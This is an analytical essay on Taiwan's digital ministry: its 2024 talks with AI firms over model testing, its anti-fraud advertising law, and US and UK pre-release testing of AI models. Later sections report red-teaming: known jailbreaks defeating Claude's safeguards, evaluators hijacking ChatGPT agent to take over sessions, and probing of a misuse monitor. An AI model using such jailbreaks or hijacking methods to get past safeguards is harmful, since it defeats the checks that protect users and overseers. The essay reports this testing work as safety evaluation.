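Tang didn't put the stronger measure on the list of three proposals. The ministry left it to legislation and asked the companies to adopt the weaker one voluntarily. This made the meeting easier, but it also makes the companies' agreement on watermarks weak evidence that they would accept anything burdensome.

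### What AIEC wanted to test

AIEC had opened in December 2023, with Meta and Microsoft at the launch, according to Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023). Its tests were meant to show developers whether a new version of a model was better or worse at things people in Taiwan cared about.

In Tang's example, AIEC might ask a model to translate "please give me some potato" into Taiwanese Mandarin. The model should use the Taiwanese word, *mǎlíngshǔ*, and not *tǔdòu*, which means potato in much of mainland China but usually peanut in Taiwan. AIEC would show the company a sample of such questions and keep the rest for the test. This is good practice because a developer with the full list could train the model on the answers.

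Most of the other criteria came from existing sources, including NIST, the EU and the International Organization for Standardization. Tang told Max Chen that accuracy in the local sense was the only criterion missing from NIST's framework. AIEC could therefore offer the companies something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and the test posed little threat to them, but it still received four different answers.

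### Meta's open models and its closed chatbot

Meta could easily allow testing of its Llama models because it published the weights. Tang said AIEC didn't need permission to test open models but would prefer an agreement. Max Chen was happy for AIEC to go ahead and said he would be interested in the results.

However, Tang had also asked for access to open models before their release. Max Chen didn't agree to this, saying only that Llama 3 was coming "in the near future". Meta released the first Llama 3 models the next day, so AIEC could test them at the same time as everyone else.

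Max Chen offered to take AIEC's standards to Meta's teams "for them to consider" before they launched the assistant in Taiwan. Tang thanked him for committing to this and conceded that the results wouldn't necessarily delay a release.

At the end of the meeting, Max Chen returned to the subject and argued that it wasn't reasonable to expect a global model to be as accurate as one tuned for a particular market. Tang agreed before Chen had finished, saying that the standard would apply to the locally adapted model, not to the foundation model it was built on.

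This was a significant concession because Meta's main contribution to AI in Taiwan was Llama, the foundation model underneath TAIDE. Under Tang's answer, the local test would apply to TAIDE and not to Llama. Tang did suggest that Meta could use TAIDE's training materials to tune its larger models, which would have shifted some of the work back to the company, but Max Chen didn't respond to the suggestion.

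### How Google misunderstood the request

Anita Chen first objected to the "submission" of language models for evaluation, which could conflict with privacy, security and trade secrets. Google would rather provide documents that explained a model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, its known risks and how to manage them. It also wanted governments to agree on international standards so that developers wouldn't have to repeat the same tests.

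Tang at first thought Google was objecting to tests on a product already in use, and explained that AIEC wanted to test new versions shortly before release. Anita Chen repeated that Google preferred documentation. Tang then said that AIEC wanted only access to an API, which lets a program send a prompt and get back an answer, and that the weights would never leave Google.

Anita Chen said the question Google had received was worded as a request to "submit the model for evaluation", and offered to take the corrected version back to the team. Tang apologised for the mistranslation and asked Google for "a similar level of commitment" to OpenAI's and Meta's within 14 days. The transcript contains no later answer from Google.

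Google had good reason to refuse the ministry's literal request, because nobody should send the weights of a valuable model to a testing centre that had been open for four months. Its worry about duplicated tests was also fair, since 30 governments could easily end up asking a developer for two weeks each.

But those arguments are much weaker against API access. AIEC's vocabulary test didn't duplicate anyone else's. A company's own documents describe only the problems it has looked for, and a team in California might never have thought to ask about potatoes.

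Anita Chen also noted, correctly, that the EU's AI Act doesn't require companies to submit their models for evaluation. But she didn't mention that the Act, as passed by the European Parliament a month earlier, lets the EU's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and request access through an API, which is much closer to what Tang was asking for.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Emma Liao of Microsoft said the company was only the licensee of the language model and probably wasn't in a position to comment. Tang then turned to "your licensor, OpenAI", and nobody asked Microsoft again.

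That was reasonable to say about GPT-4, but Microsoft sold its own product, Copilot, which was built on OpenAI's models. Microsoft decided which instructions, filters and search results to add, and these can change an answer as much as the model does. AIEC's remit covered AI products, including Copilot, and OpenAI couldn't have given AIEC access to Copilot on Microsoft's behalf.

Lee had the most to offer. OpenAI already ran a programme in which outside researchers could apply for free API credit to study its models, including their fairness, reliability and potential for misuse. Lee "imagined that we could do something similar" for AIEC, "with potentially additional levels of access", but he wanted to talk to the programme's team first. He understood from an earlier conversation with the ministry that ordinary API access could be enough for much of AIEC's work, and he said OpenAI would welcome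 AIEC's findings.

Free credit for models that are already on sale is useful to a small testing centre, but it isn't pre-release access. The "additional levels" might have included unreleased models, but Lee didn't say that they would.

The API explanation settled only what AIEC would receive. No company named a model it would open to AIEC or agreed how many days before a release testing could start. The companies didn't discuss whether AIEC could publish a bad result or what a company would have to do about one. Google also faced the problem that an unreleased model can be a trade secret, even if outsiders see only its answers.

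### From "two commitments" to "preliminary agreement"

Tang summed up the discussion of testing by saying there were now "essentially two commitments", from OpenAI and Meta. Tang said OpenAI's research programme would let AIEC warn the company about a worse model before or just as it was released, though Lee had not mentioned timing. Tang described Meta's commitment as taking longer to bring its chatbot to Taiwan, which gave AIEC time to prepare a test. Max Chen had said the launch was some way off, but only for Meta's own reasons.

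Neither company objected to the summary, though both had 14 days to correct it. Their silence is some evidence that they agreed with it, but people normally don't object when a friendly minister thanks them for their commitment.

The press release from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs used different words again.

| Company | What it said about testing | The press release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It could imagine an arrangement like its researcher programme, after internal talks | Positive, with "preliminary agreement" |
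| Meta | AIEC could test open models; Meta would ask its teams to consider AIEC's standards for the chatbot | Positive, with "preliminary agreement" |
| Google | It preferred documentation, but would take the clarified request back | Positive |
| Microsoft | It was probably not in a position to comment | Positive |

The release's term "preliminary agreement" describes OpenAI's position reasonably well but overstates Meta's. Its claim that all the companies were positive is hard to defend, because Google mostly explained why it would rather do something else and Microsoft expressed no attitude. The release also referred to "submitting language models" to AIEC, the phrase that had misled Google.

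The release was more careful about the other three requests, saying accurately that the companies had "presented established or upcoming practices". Three weeks later, Lin told Policy Lab, a team in the British civil service, that the companies had "agreed to establish upcoming practices". Lin was speaking in a second language and this may have been a slip, but a foreign official who heard it would naturally think the companies had agreed to do something for Taiwan.

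In the same call, Tang went further and described the April meeting as a "checkmark, checkmark thing" in which each company said whether it could do what the public wanted (SayIt, *2024-05-09 Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX*, 2024). In this account, Microsoft said no and OpenAI said it could. The transcript of the April meeting shows no such round of yes-or-no answers. The press release had been too favorable to Microsoft, but Tang's account was too harsh, because Microsoft had avoided saying no.

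The exaggeration mattered because Policy Lab and its consultants were studying whether online consultation makes policymaking more productive. Tang told them that what used to take vTaiwan days and months now took an afternoon. The meeting was quick, but four companies can easily be covered in an afternoon if most of them are describing things they already planned to do.

### Host and regulator

Near the end of the discussion of the poll, Tang told the companies, "I'm not speaking as a regulator here." Earlier in the meeting, Tang had said that "as of this week" the ministry was the competent authority for large online advertising platforms, and that it would begin by working with such platforms, "Meta in particular", on ways to evaluate how well they handled deception.

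Tang was probably referring to a notice issued two days before the meeting. It added a category for internet advertising platforms to the Ministry of Economic Affairs' list of official business categories, *公司行號及有限合夥營業項目代碼表 8.0* (2024), and named moda as the authority in charge. The entry cites no underlying law and requires no licence, so on its own it gave moda little beyond that designation.

The government's real powers were to come from an anti-fraud bill. Tang told the companies that the bill would include some of the measures they had just discussed, and that they would talk further about "the more regulatory parts". The day before the cabinet considered the bill, the Ministry of Digital Affairs said that large advertising platforms might need agents in Taiwan, as Taipei Times (2024) reported. The cabinet approved the package on 9 May. Under it, platforms would face heavy fines and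 even suspension if they didn't help to identify, report and remove fraudulent content, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). The ministry later announced that it had used the resulting law to fine Meta.

The poll was part of this plan from the start. A few days before participants met, Tang told the Global Taiwan Institute's delegation that the ministry would use the results to press for the law, with the message "This is what the people across parties already want, so please pass it". Tang was therefore hosting a public discussion and, at the same time, seeking voluntary promises on the public's behalf, recruiting companies for the ministry's testing centre and preparing to regulate two of the four guests as advertising platforms.

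Combining these jobs has some advantages. Companies often make voluntary concessions because they expect a government to legislate if they don't, so a minister with a bill on the way is harder to ignore than a non-profit presenting survey results. Tang was also open about having both roles. The companies heard about the new authority and the bill during the meeting, and anyone can read the exchange.

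But it gave them good reason to be cautious. If Google had named a date for its penalties, the ministry could have turned that into a deadline. If Meta had offered a new safeguard for advertisements, that safeguard might have become a legal minimum in the bill. It is fairly natural for a policy team in that position to think it can't be blamed for a promise it never made. The company is safest when it describes what it already does, promises to send a link and waits to see the draft.

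The double role may also have affected how the ministry reported the meeting. Tang had promoted this way of making policy for years and wanted parliament to act on the poll. Reporting two commitments would have helped that case more than reporting a conditional offer and many polite deferrals.

The new authority didn't help much with AIEC, however. It covered advertising, as did the duties the bill would place on platforms. Neither let the ministry require access to an unreleased language model, so Tang wasn't speaking as a regulator on this issue. OpenAI, which didn't sell advertising at the time and had little to fear from the bill, made the best offer on testing. Google, which had a large advertising business in Taiwan, offered documents.

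## What became of the requests in Taiwan

Three months after the April meeting, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that made parts of two requests compulsory, but only for advertising. Platforms must suspend the accounts of suspected scam advertisers, and advertisements that use AI to imitate a person must carry a notice. The law doesn't require chatbots to cite their sources or image generators to sign their images. No foreign developer appears to have given AIEC pre-release access.

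Tang had left the ministry in May 2024, so other ministers put the law into effect and decided what to do about everything else.

### What the law requires

The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act is much broader than anything the poll discussed. It also puts duties on banks, virtual-asset businesses and telecoms companies, according to a summary by an official at Taiwan's Intellectual Property Office. The Presidential Office (總統府, 2024) published the Act on 31 July in the same gazette as changes to the laws on surveillance, criminal procedure and money laundering.

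The advertising rules apply only to large platforms. The ministry considers how likely scammers are to use a platform and whether its monthly visitors exceed 5% of Taiwan's population. The ministry's notes on these criteria cite Britain's Online Safety Act as a model. The first list of covered platforms, from September 2024, named Google, Meta, LINE and TikTok, according to *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide to Taiwan's Act by the law firm Winkler Partners. OpenAI and Microsoft, the other two companies at the April meeting, weren't on the list.

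A listed platform must verify who is placing an advertisement and who is paying for it, and normally show users both names. If the platform learns of a suspected scam advertisement, or the authorities notify it of one, it has 24 hours to remove or block the advertisement. It must also suspend the advertiser's account for a reasonable period. A platform that fails to do this may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser. Listed platforms must also write a fraud prevention plan and publish a report every year.

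Winkler Partners put the usual fines at NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $7,000 to $345,000), with further fines if the platform doesn't fix the problem. *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules* (Shan, 2024) gave a maximum of NT$25 million for missing the 24-hour limit. In serious cases the government can also slow or block access to a platform.

The ministry's verification rules are weaker than Tang's plan, which called for a digital signature on every advertisement. Advertisers can prove their identity with a signature certificate, but they can also use an identity document together with another check, such as a one-time password, a bank account check or a live video call. This is easier for small businesses, but a scammer who takes over a verified account can advertise in its owner's name. A signature on each advertisement would make that harder.

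### Where the duties came from

Tang credits the poll with much of this. In testimony to Canada's Senate (*A Good Enough Ancestor*, 2026), Tang said that Taiwan had implemented ideas from the assembly, including joint liability, "know-your-customer rules" and slower connections for foreign platforms that ignored the liability rules. None of the three is among the 17 proposals in the poll's published results.

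| Duty or penalty in the 2024 law | Closest proposal in the poll, with final support | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Verify advertisers | None | 2023 rule for advertisers of financial products |
| Label AI-made likenesses in advertisements | Require users to label AI content (89.7%) | None found |
| Remove scam advertisements within 24 hours | None | 2023 rule for investment advertisements |
| Suspend the advertiser's account | Suspend users who seriously violate standards (86.9%) | None found |
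| Share liability for victims' losses | None | Existing rule for investment advertisements |
| Pay fines | Impose large fines on platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity (85.5%) | 2023 fines for late removal |
| Face slower or blocked connections | None | None found |

The labels, suspensions and fines match the poll reasonably well, although participants were asked about false information, not fraud. The other main duties mostly extended older rules. In October 2023, Taipei Times reported that platforms had to take down suspected investment scams within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 each time. Tang had described the liability rule to Lessig a month earlier. Tang also told OpenAI about the signature amendment and the planned anti-fraud act four days before the poll.

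Participants may well have suggested similar things. In Sun's interview *doing DOGE right (ft. audrey tang)*, Tang said that people in one room wanted Facebook to be liable for a victim's full loss, and people in another wanted to slow TikTok's connection. But the joint liability rule existed before the government held the discussion, so it can't have come from there, and the ministry published no vote on either idea.

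Fraud policy also had a long history of its own. In a study of telecoms and online fraud, the Control Yuan counted more than 20,000 cases in 2023, a record. By then the government had issued successive action plans and was amending five laws. It then introduced a package of four laws that included the new Act.

### Scam advertisements before and after

Removing advertisements one at a time hadn't worked. According to a July 2024 bulletin from the National Police Agency (內政部警政署), police asked platforms to take down more than 130,000 investment scam advertisements between June 2023 and June 2024, but similar ones kept coming back.

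The ministry told Reuters that stricter rules over the past year had cut investment scam advertisements by 96% and impersonation by 94%, according to *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* (2026), from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, reports that scam advertisements fell from 77,000 a week to below 900, a drop of nearly 99%.

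These figures seem to depend largely on the ministry's own detection system. In May 2024 the system inspected about 30,000 items a day and reported 5,000 to 10,000 as suspicious, according to GovInsider's *Taiwan’s digital ministry uses AI to combat online fraud and deep fakes*. That is up to 70,000 a week, close to the 77,000 in the later comparison. Such a count is useful for following a trend, but it isn't a random sample of what people in Taiwan see. It can fall because there are fewer scams or because scammers have switched to places or wording that the scanner doesn't check.

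A platform can also target its deletions at the places where a regulator looks. Internal documents that Reuters reviewed show that Meta did this in Japan. Staff identified the terms people used to look for scams in Meta's public library of advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what they found. Meta replied that this wasn't misleading because it removed the advertisements from its platforms too. The documents don't show Meta doing this in Taiwan, but the possibility is a good reason to want a second measure.

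Other measures mostly show an improvement, though a smaller one:

| Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud cases a day, from December 2024 to March 2025 | 186 to 90, down 52% | Anti-fraud Command Center, in TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025) |
| Other fraud cases a day, same period | 314 to 250, down 20% | As above |
| Scam advertisements on Meta and Google reported through the financial regulator, January to May 2025 | Up 7.1% on a year earlier | Financial regulator, in Anue (鉅亨網) |
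| Scam calls and texts in 2025 | Down 37% on 2024 | Gogolook, in Focus Taiwan's *Phone, text scam attempts fall 36.97% year-on-year in Taiwan* (2026) |

The 48% in the TVBS headline is a mistake, since 90 is 48% of 186. The rise in reports to the financial regulator doesn't necessarily mean there were more scams, because people may have become better at spotting them. But it is some evidence against the claim that scam advertisements had practically disappeared.

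Tang told Sun in 2025 that people opening Facebook or YouTube wouldn't see "any fraudulent celebrity advertisements anymore", and later called the problem "all but solved in Taiwan". However, TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 32% spike in online fraud cases in one week* (2025) reports that the ministry confirmed 3,401 cases of online fraud of all kinds in one week that spring, up 32% on the week before.

Some of the fraud has changed form. In August 2026 KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reported that fraud was falling overall while online shopping fraud was surging. Criminals were luring people by offering free gifts and cheap farm produce in posts on Threads, Meta's text-based network. Checking advertisers' identities does little to stop this because ordinary posts aren't paid advertisements.

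### What brought the numbers down

Meta's internal tests give the best estimate of what verification alone achieved. Reuters found that verification immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the markets that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. Most of the reported 96% fall must therefore have come from something besides the initial identity checks. It would be wrong to credit the law with just 29 points, though, because the figure covers only the immediate effect of verification, and the law did other things as well.

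The timing also suggests this. The ministry was already reporting a decline in scam advertisements in December 2024, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Grapples with Intensifying Cybercrime* (2025), but the duties to verify and disclose began only on 1 January 2025. Platforms may have started complying early. The government was also scanning advertisements and running a website where the public could report them. DKI APCSS credits better coordination between agencies, automated detection, and work with companies and legislators, and doesn't mention the poll.

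The threat of penalties mattered to Meta. After the 2023 rule on financial advertisers, Meta asked for more time, got it and still didn't satisfy the government. Taiwan then required it to verify every advertiser, with a possible fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply. Elsewhere its policy was "reactive only", meaning it accepted universal verification only where the law required it.

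The fines Taiwan has imposed are small. The first, in May 2025, was NT$1 million for two advertisements that didn't disclose who was behind them, Taipei Times reported. The second was NT$15 million for 23 cases, according to TRT World's *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency* (2025). A later fine followed complaints from Taipei's city government that Meta had missed the 24-hour deadline for 77 of 1,623 advertisements. The total for 2025 was about $590,000. Meta had estimated that advertisements breaking its own rules on scams and banned products brought in $342 million a year in Taiwan, so the company was presumably more worried about possible future fines.

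The law also moved some of the harm abroad. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often in other countries. According to one internal document, the revenue was "rerouted" and the harm would be too. Taiwan could reasonably put its own citizens first, but anyone recommending its law as a model should also count the victims in other countries.

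Tang's best argument for the poll is political. Tang told Sun that earlier attempts to give the government more power online had failed because people feared censorship, and no party had a majority in the new legislature. A poll showing support across party lines could have reassured nervous legislators, and the bill did pass quickly.

On the other hand, as Tang said in the same interview, "there's no pro-fraud faction in the political system". Legislators were demanding more action. The ministry's July 2024 report on fraud reproduced one of their complaints, that the government's action plan mentioned the interior ministry 127 times and moda only ten. A similar law would probably have passed without the poll. The poll probably helped the ministry to defend the bill, but there's little evidence that public deliberation caused the fall in scam advertisements.

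### AIEC's 163 models

According to Taiwan News, the digital minister Lin Yi-jing announced that the testing centre had assessed 163 language models by August 2026. Lin gave three criteria: understanding of Traditional Chinese, understanding of Taiwanese society, and fit with Taiwan's values.

AIEC can do this without the developers' help, but it needs their cooperation to test a model before release. No foreign developer is on record as having allowed such testing, and nothing public shows that OpenAI's offer of a researcher-style arrangement went any further. The results are now mainly for users, and Lin hopes users will better understand what different models can do and what risks they carry.

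AIEC published one evaluation on 6 May 2026, which included a separate measure of "Taiwan values". Wang reported in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5* that ACE-1, a model from the Taiwanese company APMIC, ranked first on that measure and in the top five overall. A version of ACE-1 had also passed a certification test under AIEC, according to mashdigi's *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification*.

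A local model may well deserve to win a test of local knowledge, but the ministry also promotes Taiwan's AI industry. Lin wants to export Taiwanese AI services and expects AIEC to test specialised models for law and finance. A foreign developer could reasonably hesitate to give an unreleased model to a body that ranks it against models from companies the same ministry wants to help. "Values" are much harder to score than the word for potato, and whoever writes the questions has a lot of influence over which model wins.

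AIEC may be neglecting the test that the poll's participants supported, since information integrity isn't one of ministry official Timmy Lin's three criteria. Soon after the April meeting, Lin also described plans to evaluate image, audio and multimodal models, hold exchanges with foreign bodies and help private testing laboratories. All 163 assessments, however, are of language models.

### The AI Basic Act

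The basic law on AI that the cabinet was drafting in 2023 didn't pass until the end of 2025. The Taipei Times reported that the legislature was considering rival bills from opposition members at a hearing in April 2025, where moda's deputy minister said the ministry wasn't ready to present its own bill.

The Act is mostly a framework for government. It sets out principles such as human autonomy, privacy, transparency and accountability, and makes the National Science and Technology Council the lead authority. The ministry's main job under the Act is to classify AI risks so that other ministries can decide what rules they need.

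The ministry issued that classification on 7 July 2026. According to Taiwan's Central News Agency, it has three classes: flaws in the design of an AI system, problems in how people use and interact with it after release, and effects on society and the environment. They contain 20 subcategories in total. Each ministry is supposed to list the uses of AI in its area, assess the risks and check whether existing law covers them. The third class could include the slow, chronic harms that Tang had wanted the Bletchley summit to measure. But none of this gives the ministry access to a developer's models.

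Responsibility for overall AI strategy has moved up to the cabinet. Premier Cho Jung-tai chaired the first meeting of a national AI strategy committee on 23 June 2026. The Central News Agency reported that it focused on "sovereign AI", built on local data and democratic values, with education, medicine, finance and justice as the first areas. Sovereign AI roughly means models that reflect Taiwan's perspective and computing centres under its own laws. An opinion writer in the Liberty Times welcomed the coordination but wanted the government to set out the division of work between ministries in procedures that ordinary people could understand.

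### An assembly for every risk?

In 2026 Tang said that the ministry had held assemblies on information integrity and on the public sector's use of AI, "and now they do this for every category of AI risk". According to Tang, the ministry brings together the people harmed by each kind of AI system, and those people set the terms on which it can enter Taiwan.

The ministry's public record doesn't support this claim, which would mean as many as 20 assemblies if the programme followed the ministry's subcategories. When the legislature passed the Basic Act, it also asked for studies of AI's effects on children, human rights and gender, which would have been an obvious occasion to ask the people affected. The ministry published three reports, described by the Central News Agency in July 2026, in which experts assessed the risks. They put deepfakes among the top three in every report.

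None of the nine chapter headings in the ministry's April 2026 report to the legislature mentions assemblies either, although the headings could omit a small project. The closest recent example is a 2026 workshop on sovereign AI near Washington, where the organisers used AI-assisted deliberation to summarise where participants agreed and disagreed. Deputy minister Hou Yi-hsiu spoke there, according to Yam News (蕃新聞). However, an academic conference hosted the workshop, and the participants were experts and academics from several countries.

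Tang may have been describing a plan, or smaller consultations that the ministry didn't publicise. The ministry seems to have dropped even the more modest aim that Tang announced in April 2024, of holding at least two assemblies a year.

### After Tang

In a first presentation to a legislative committee, Tang's successor, Huang Yen-nun, set out three goals: fighting fraud, making digital systems more resilient and developing the digital economy. Legislators mostly wanted to talk about fraud, as Taipei Times' *Ministry to build fraud-reporting system* shows. Lin, Huang's deputy, had become minister by October 2025.

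The ministry still works closely with companies. In *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* (September 2026), it described regular meetings with Meta, Google, LINE and TikTok. Officials report new fraud patterns to the platforms, which use them to train their detection systems. This is probably more practical cooperation than Tang got from Meta or Google on AI safety, but it takes place under a law, and the ministry can fine the companies.

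The public learns less from the announcement than from Tang's transcripts, because it mostly repeats figures that the companies chose. Google reported blocking or removing 8.3 billion advertisements worldwide in 2025, from which people in Taiwan learn almost nothing. Meta reported removing 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, which is more relevant but hard to judge without knowing how many got through.

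The ministry's published work now rarely mentions OpenAI or Anthropic. There have been no later conversations like Tang's with Zaremba, Hairston or Chahal. The ministry also lost its link with CIP when Tang, who continued to represent CIP abroad, left. Hou still uses some of the earlier language, talking about ministries, companies, civil society and researchers governing AI together.

The minister's departure does not fully explain what happened. Fraud was costing people their savings, the new law gave the ministry a lot of work, and any minister would have been under pressure to focus on fraud. But the work with stronger institutional support generally lasted better. AIEC had staff and a budget, and it continued. The advertising rules were backed by law and became stricter. The relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic depended only on a partnership through CIP and the minister's own contacts,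 and neither the companies nor later ministers were obliged to continue it.

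## Agreements that let governments test models early

Britain's AI Safety Institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its public release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. That August, the American institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Early testing gives a government a chance to find a problem before it reaches the public. No foreign developer gave moda that chance. Even with early testing, the company still decides whether and when to release the model.

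### From signature to result

The 2024 memoranda set out a general framework for access to "major new models" before and after release and for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The US institute also planned to give the companies feedback, working closely with the British institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told FedScoop that the company wanted to use the US institute's expertise to test its models rigorously before widespread deployment.

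When a model is nearly ready for release, the company lets government evaluators use it, often in a version with some or all of the safeguards removed. If a model refuses to discuss a dangerous virus, the refusal shows very little about what the model can do, and someone who got around the safeguards might learn much more from it. Evaluators therefore want to measure both the model's capabilities and how well its safeguards work.

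The evaluators then run their own tests. In autumn 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each using its own set of tests. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. In most of the American safeguard tests, publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's restrictions) got the model to answer requests it should have refused. The institutes noted that other models had the same weakness.

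Anthropic received the findings before it released the model in October, but the public didn't get them until 19 November, four weeks after the release. The delay makes sense for a security flaw, since publishing it early would help attackers, but it also prevents customers from using the results to decide whether to wait before using the model.

The institutes had no obligation to publish anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, points out that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about testing and didn't cover every frontier developer.

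### Two flaws in ChatGPT's agent

The arrangement worked at its best in a 2025 test, which OpenAI described that September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. The US institute had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

In July, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for users, and used that access to learn how the system was built. It then attacked the released version with a team that included specialists in ordinary cybersecurity and in AI agents.

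They found two new security flaws. The flaws would have been of little use on their own because of other protections, but the team combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

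This account of a quick repair comes from OpenAI itself, and companies are more willing to publicise flaws they have fixed than flaws they haven't. The case is also an imperfect example of pre-release testing, because the team attacked a product that people were already using. Still, the attack required two kinds of expertise that are rarely found together, and OpenAI's own testers had missed it.

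That year, Britain's institute looked for ways round OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unusually deep access, including unreleased versions of the safeguards and the internal reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes, and others led OpenAI to retrain its filters or change how it enforced its policies.

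### Google and Microsoft sign

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

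Google and Microsoft had both attended Tang's meeting in April 2024, where Google worried about having to repeat the same tests for one government after another. The US commerce secretary had since made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, which addressed that concern, at least within the United States.

The new agreements focus much more on national security than the old ones did. They allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government can take part through a task force called TRAINS. NIST says the agreements' purposes include supporting "voluntary product improvements" and helping the government understand how American AI compares with other countries'.

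The same tests can serve safety testers, who want to know whether a model is fit to release, and intelligence analysts, who want to know what it can do and who else has one like it. But the analysts have no particular reason to publish the results or get anything fixed.

### The June 2026 order

In the spring of 2026 the White House considered a draft executive order that would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. President Trump rejected the order on 21 May, worried that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web.

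Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. Its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and the process for a new model goes roughly like this:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and the defence of secret government systems, works with other agencies on a classified test of how good models are at cyberattacks.
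2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is good enough at them to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides.
3. If it does count, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include operators of power grids or banks, who could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

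The review period is at most 30 days and ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. A company that offered two days would still be within the terms. News reports often described this, slightly inaccurately, as a review 30 days before release.

Every step is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models. OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). This helped the White House, because a voluntary scheme would have little point without the biggest developers. Complying probably required fairly little of OpenAI, because it had already been giving the government early access under its own agreement for nearly two years.

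The three arrangements differ as follows.

| | US agreements with developers | June 2026 order | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Major new models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Models that the NSA judges highly capable in cyberattacks | New models, as each company allows |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before and after release |
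| Who chooses the tests | Government evaluators | The NSA and other agencies | The institute |
| Who sees the findings | The agencies and the developer | The agencies, and developers "as appropriate" | The institute and the developer, sometimes US officials |
| Publication | Optional | No provision for it | Optional |
| Power to delay a release | None | None | None |

The Congressional Research Service said the order could fall short if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. It warned that collecting sensitive details about models and security flaws in federal systems would make those systems a target. It also noted that the focus had shifted from whether AI systems act on human values to whether they help or hinder hackers.

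The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and don't depend on AI companies for money. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because companies currently can't tell why a rival got a powerful model first.

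Publishing those criteria seems clearly right. The research centres would help with technical errors, but they get most of their funding from defence contracts, so they are less independent of the agencies than of the developers.

The government was supposed to turn the order into a working framework within 60 days. In early July it was still negotiating with the companies over benchmarks, timelines and who in the United States and abroad should get access to models, according to Stan (2026), *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework, but it didn't release the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House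 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

There is a decent case for keeping the test questions secret, as AIEC planned to do by keeping most of its questions from the companies, but it's harder to think of a security reason for hiding the starting date.

### A recall outside the agreements

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed it could block access to a model anyway. On 12 June it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

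These models had already been through early testing. Anthropic says the US government, the British institute, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets a model to help with a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find narrower methods, since no developer knows how to prevent all of them.

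Someone found a jailbreak, and Anthropic believes this was the reason for the directive. The government's letter contained no details. Anthropic says the technique exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak.

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so its description of the danger should be treated with some caution, but the government published no evidence to check it against. When evaluators reported a flaw in ChatGPT agent that could give someone else access to a user's accounts, OpenAI fixed it in a day and kept the product on sale. With Fable, by contrast, the government had apparently given Anthropic only verbal evidence of a narrower problem before cutting off everyone's access to the model.

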